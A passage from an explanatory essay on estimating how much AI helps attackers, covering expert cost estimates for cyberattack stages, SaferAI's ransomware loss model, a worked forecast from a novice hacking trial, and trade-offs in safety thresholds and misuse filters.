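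One way to choose is by cost. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) asked ten of Google's hacking experts to estimate the working days and expenses needed to repeat each stage of 13 highly damaging attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry. The experts assumed that a Google security expert of average skill did the work without AI. On average, preparing the malicious tools accounted for 36 per cent of the cost, researching the target for 19 per cent, and installing the tools on the victim's system for only 3 per cent.

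These shares limit how much AI can save. If a stage accounts for a share *c* of the cost and AI removes a fraction *f* of that, then

> attacks affordable on the same budget = 1 / (1 − c × f) times as many

If AI prepared the tools for free, the same budget would pay for 1.56 times as many attacks, compared with 1.03 times if AI installed them for free. A very strong test result on installation would therefore matter little to an attacker who could already do every step of an attack.

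Rodriguez and colleagues define a bottleneck as any stage that takes at least 10 per cent of the resources. This is looser than defining it as a step that limits the total harm, since a stage that takes many resources may have no fixed capacity. The estimates don't apply to beginners, who may be unable to complete a stage however many resources they have.

### Turning test scores into dollars

The nonprofit SaferAI has tried to connect tests with harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, each estimating the yearly losses from a different kind of attack. One covers ransomware groups of about ten people that exploit software flaws to attack companies with 75 to 250 employees.

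The calculation starts with a world in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help.

| Input | Best estimate | Low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Separate ranges for each step |
| Ransom, averaged over all successful attacks | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

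> 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Each input depends on its own chain of assumptions. To estimate the number of groups, the researchers started with about 700 ransomware affiliates and assumed that about 200 were ten-person groups. They estimated that 40 per cent of these groups target companies of the right size, that 40 per cent of those groups both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 per cent of the groups that do both break in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten.

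The 6.4 per cent comes from multiplying the chances of completing each step, including 60 per cent for getting in, 50 per cent for running malicious code and 65 per cent for spreading through the network. It implies about 13 successful attacks per group each year. Murray and colleagues cite historical figures that suggest three to six per affiliate, so their estimate may be too high, although a ten-person group would probably manage more attacks than a lone affiliate.

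If the chance of success stays at 6.4 per cent, the yearly loss ranges from $1.7 million with every other input at its low value to $2.4 billion with every other input at its high value.

Next, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each input would change if AI could solve certain problems from two hacking benchmarks. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the low and high values. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. The researchers turned the answers into probability distributions and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are about the total.

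It also took a lot of the experts' time, so for the other eight models the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the part of five experts. They tried this on the ransomware model too. The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

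In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 increased estimated losses. In the other two, which cover elite espionage and ransomware against large companies, it decreased them. According to the simulated experts, AI tools could slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some very high values and lowered the average, so the decrease may come partly from the method.

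Some links between the benchmarks and the attack are weak as well. The researchers tied success in extorting a ransom to a benchmark that includes cryptography puzzles, which they acknowledged was not an ideal match. They also assumed that attackers had full access to AI's abilities, and they did not account for new defences. Both choices would tend to make the estimates too high.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing them is still useful because critics can identify the input they disagree with. This is an advantage over a verdict such as "moderate risk", which rests on the same guesses without stating them.

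### Reading an 18-point gain

In RAND's hacking trial, AI raised novices' completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points. That gain was not statistically significant, but suppose it is real. A forecaster would still need at least seven other quantities to predict how many more attacks would succeed each year and how many of those would become public. The ranges below are illustrative.

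| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who attempt such attacks with AI each year | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Attempts per novice | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| True gain on the test, in percentage points | 8 | 18 | 40 |
| Share of the gain that carries over to real targets | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Share of attempts in which safeguards don't prevent the help | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Share of successful attacks that victims detect | 20% | 40% | 80% |
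| Share of those in which investigators recognise AI | 5% | 15% | 45% |
| Share of recognised cases that somebody publishes | 10% | 20% | 40% |

The middle values give

> 5,000 × 3 × 0.18 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 81 extra successful attacks a year
>
> 81 × 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.2 ≈ 1 of them made public

Using the low value for every input gives about one extra success every six years, and using the high values gives 40,500 a year. The inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction, so a better estimate lets them vary independently. If each input's range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, and the values follow lognormal distributions, the 90 per cent range for the result is about 3 to 1,900 extra successes a year. The range for extra successes that become public is 0.03 to 31 a year.

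Very little of this uncertainty comes from the trial. Even if a perfect trial showed that the gain was exactly 18 points, the range for extra successes would narrow only to between about 4 and 1,700. If the forecaster instead knew that exactly 5,000 novices would try, it would narrow to between about 9 and 690. A larger trial would help establish whether AI improves performance, but forecasting attacks depends more on knowing who would try and how well the test represents real targets.

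The table also assumes that all these novices would have tried without AI. Suppose 40 per cent succeed on the test without AI and 58 per cent with it. For someone who would not have tried without AI, the added chance of success is 58 percentage points, not 18. If half the novices were in this group, the middle estimate would roughly double.

None of these figures measures harm until someone adds the loss per attack, and novices may mostly hit small targets.

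### Deciding before the evidence is clear

AI companies apply stricter safeguards when a model may have crossed a capability threshold set in their safety policies, without waiting for forecasts like these. In 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and applied stricter safeguards to it, but judged that the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 didn't need them.

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) objects that companies seldom explain how their results support their conclusions. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI did not say why this fell short of that threshold or what result would have crossed it. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice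 tests without comparing them with human scores.

One reader defended high thresholds, arguing that the tests did not require long-term memory or continuous learning and so revealed little about practical usefulness. That is a reasonable argument for requiring a very high score, and Active Site's trial partly supports it. But the argument doesn't justify keeping the required score secret, and the reader agreed that Anthropic's lack of transparency was a problem.

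Murray and colleagues have a different objection, which is that a company that measures only capability can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they reduce it enough.

The argument for acting early, that a missed danger costs more than a false alarm, can be written as a rule. If safeguards cost *C*, and would prevent expected harm *L* if the model really is dangerous, they are worth having when

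> chance that the model is dangerous > C / L

Suppose the safeguards cost $10 million in lost business and delayed research, and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. They are then justified if the chance that it is dangerous is above 1 per cent, even if nobody can show that an attack is likely. But *L*, the harm prevented, may be as uncertain as the forecast above, and a large enough guess at it would justify any precaution.

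False alarms also harm people. Suppose a biology filter receives a million requests, of which ten are dangerous. If it catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest, it stops nine dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, some of which may come from people working on vaccines. Paskov and colleagues warn that weak or poorly documented studies can lead to unnecessary obligations as well as false confidence.

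Vaccaro and colleagues accept more false alarms to miss fewer dangers. They want trials to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, and they oppose strict corrections for testing many tasks at once. Without any correction, if AI has no effect on any of 20 independent tasks, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will show a significant result at the usual 5 per cent level. They propose reporting both corrected and uncorrected results so that readers can see how much the correction matters.

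Decisions that are harder to reverse should require more evidence. A company can relax a filter if a later trial is reassuring, but it can't take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Ambiguous results are therefore a stronger reason to delay releasing a model's weights than to delay offering a hosted model.

### Better measurements

Researchers could learn more from each trial by focusing on the steps that limit attackers. In a long task, most participants may fail early, so few reach the later steps and researchers learn little about those steps. In Active Site's DNA task, for example, many people chose the wrong pieces before their laboratory skill could matter. A follow-up could give everyone a correct plan and measure only how well they carry it out. Researchers would still need to combine it with trials of the whole task, because a plan written with AI's help may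 cause later mistakes that a correct plan would not.

Repeating trials with current models would deal with outdated results, but a large laboratory trial for every new model is unrealistic. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores:

> uplift ≈ β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

Researchers would estimate the weights (*β*) from past trials and run a new trial when the prediction crossed a set level. But by mid-2026 biology had only eleven published comparisons, with different tasks and kinds of participants, which is far too few to estimate several weights reliably.

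SecureBio's version of the idea needs fewer trials. It would look for "correlates of uplift", test results that track how much a model helps people in the laboratory. If researchers find in a trial's records that a model misled people about a particular method, they can write a test for that mistake and run it on each new model. Such a test is specific and takes little effort to run, but a model that no longer makes the mistake may still fail to help, because the user may go wrong somewhere else. Researchers would have to run occasional new trials to check that the test results still track uplift.

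For hacking, researchers can rerun the task itself with an agent, as RAND did for less than $20. Companies could also compare misuse by customers who get a new technology early with misuse by those who get it later, if the order doesn't depend on who the customers are. One of Paskov and colleagues' practitioners noted that companies often stage releases this way, which creates a natural comparison. It would measure attempts by real users, including malicious ones, whom no trial can recruit. But serious misuse is rare, so the comparison would work better for fraud and routine hacking than for biology.

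A database linking provider logs to real incidents would address the largest gaps in the forecast. Google has some of the data this would require. Rodriguez and colleagues used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with investigations of breaches by Google's security firm Mandiant, to choose which kinds of attack to test. They used the two sources to find common patterns but did not report which requests to a model led to which breaches.

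Matching individual cases would show how often AI-assisted attempts succeed and which steps AI helped with. It could also help estimate how many attacks go unreported. Suppose AI companies' logs reveal 100 successful attacks in a year, investigators of break-ins independently identify 80 attacks that used those companies' models, and 20 attacks appear on both lists. The investigators found a fifth of the attacks in the logs. If they also found a fifth of all such attacks, their 80 are a fifth of a total of about 400, although the two lists together contain only 160.

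The estimate would be too low if conspicuous attacks were more likely to appear on both lists. Companies would also have to share sensitive records about customers and victims, perhaps through a trusted body that published only totals. The estimate would exclude attacks by criminals who run open-weight models on their own computers.
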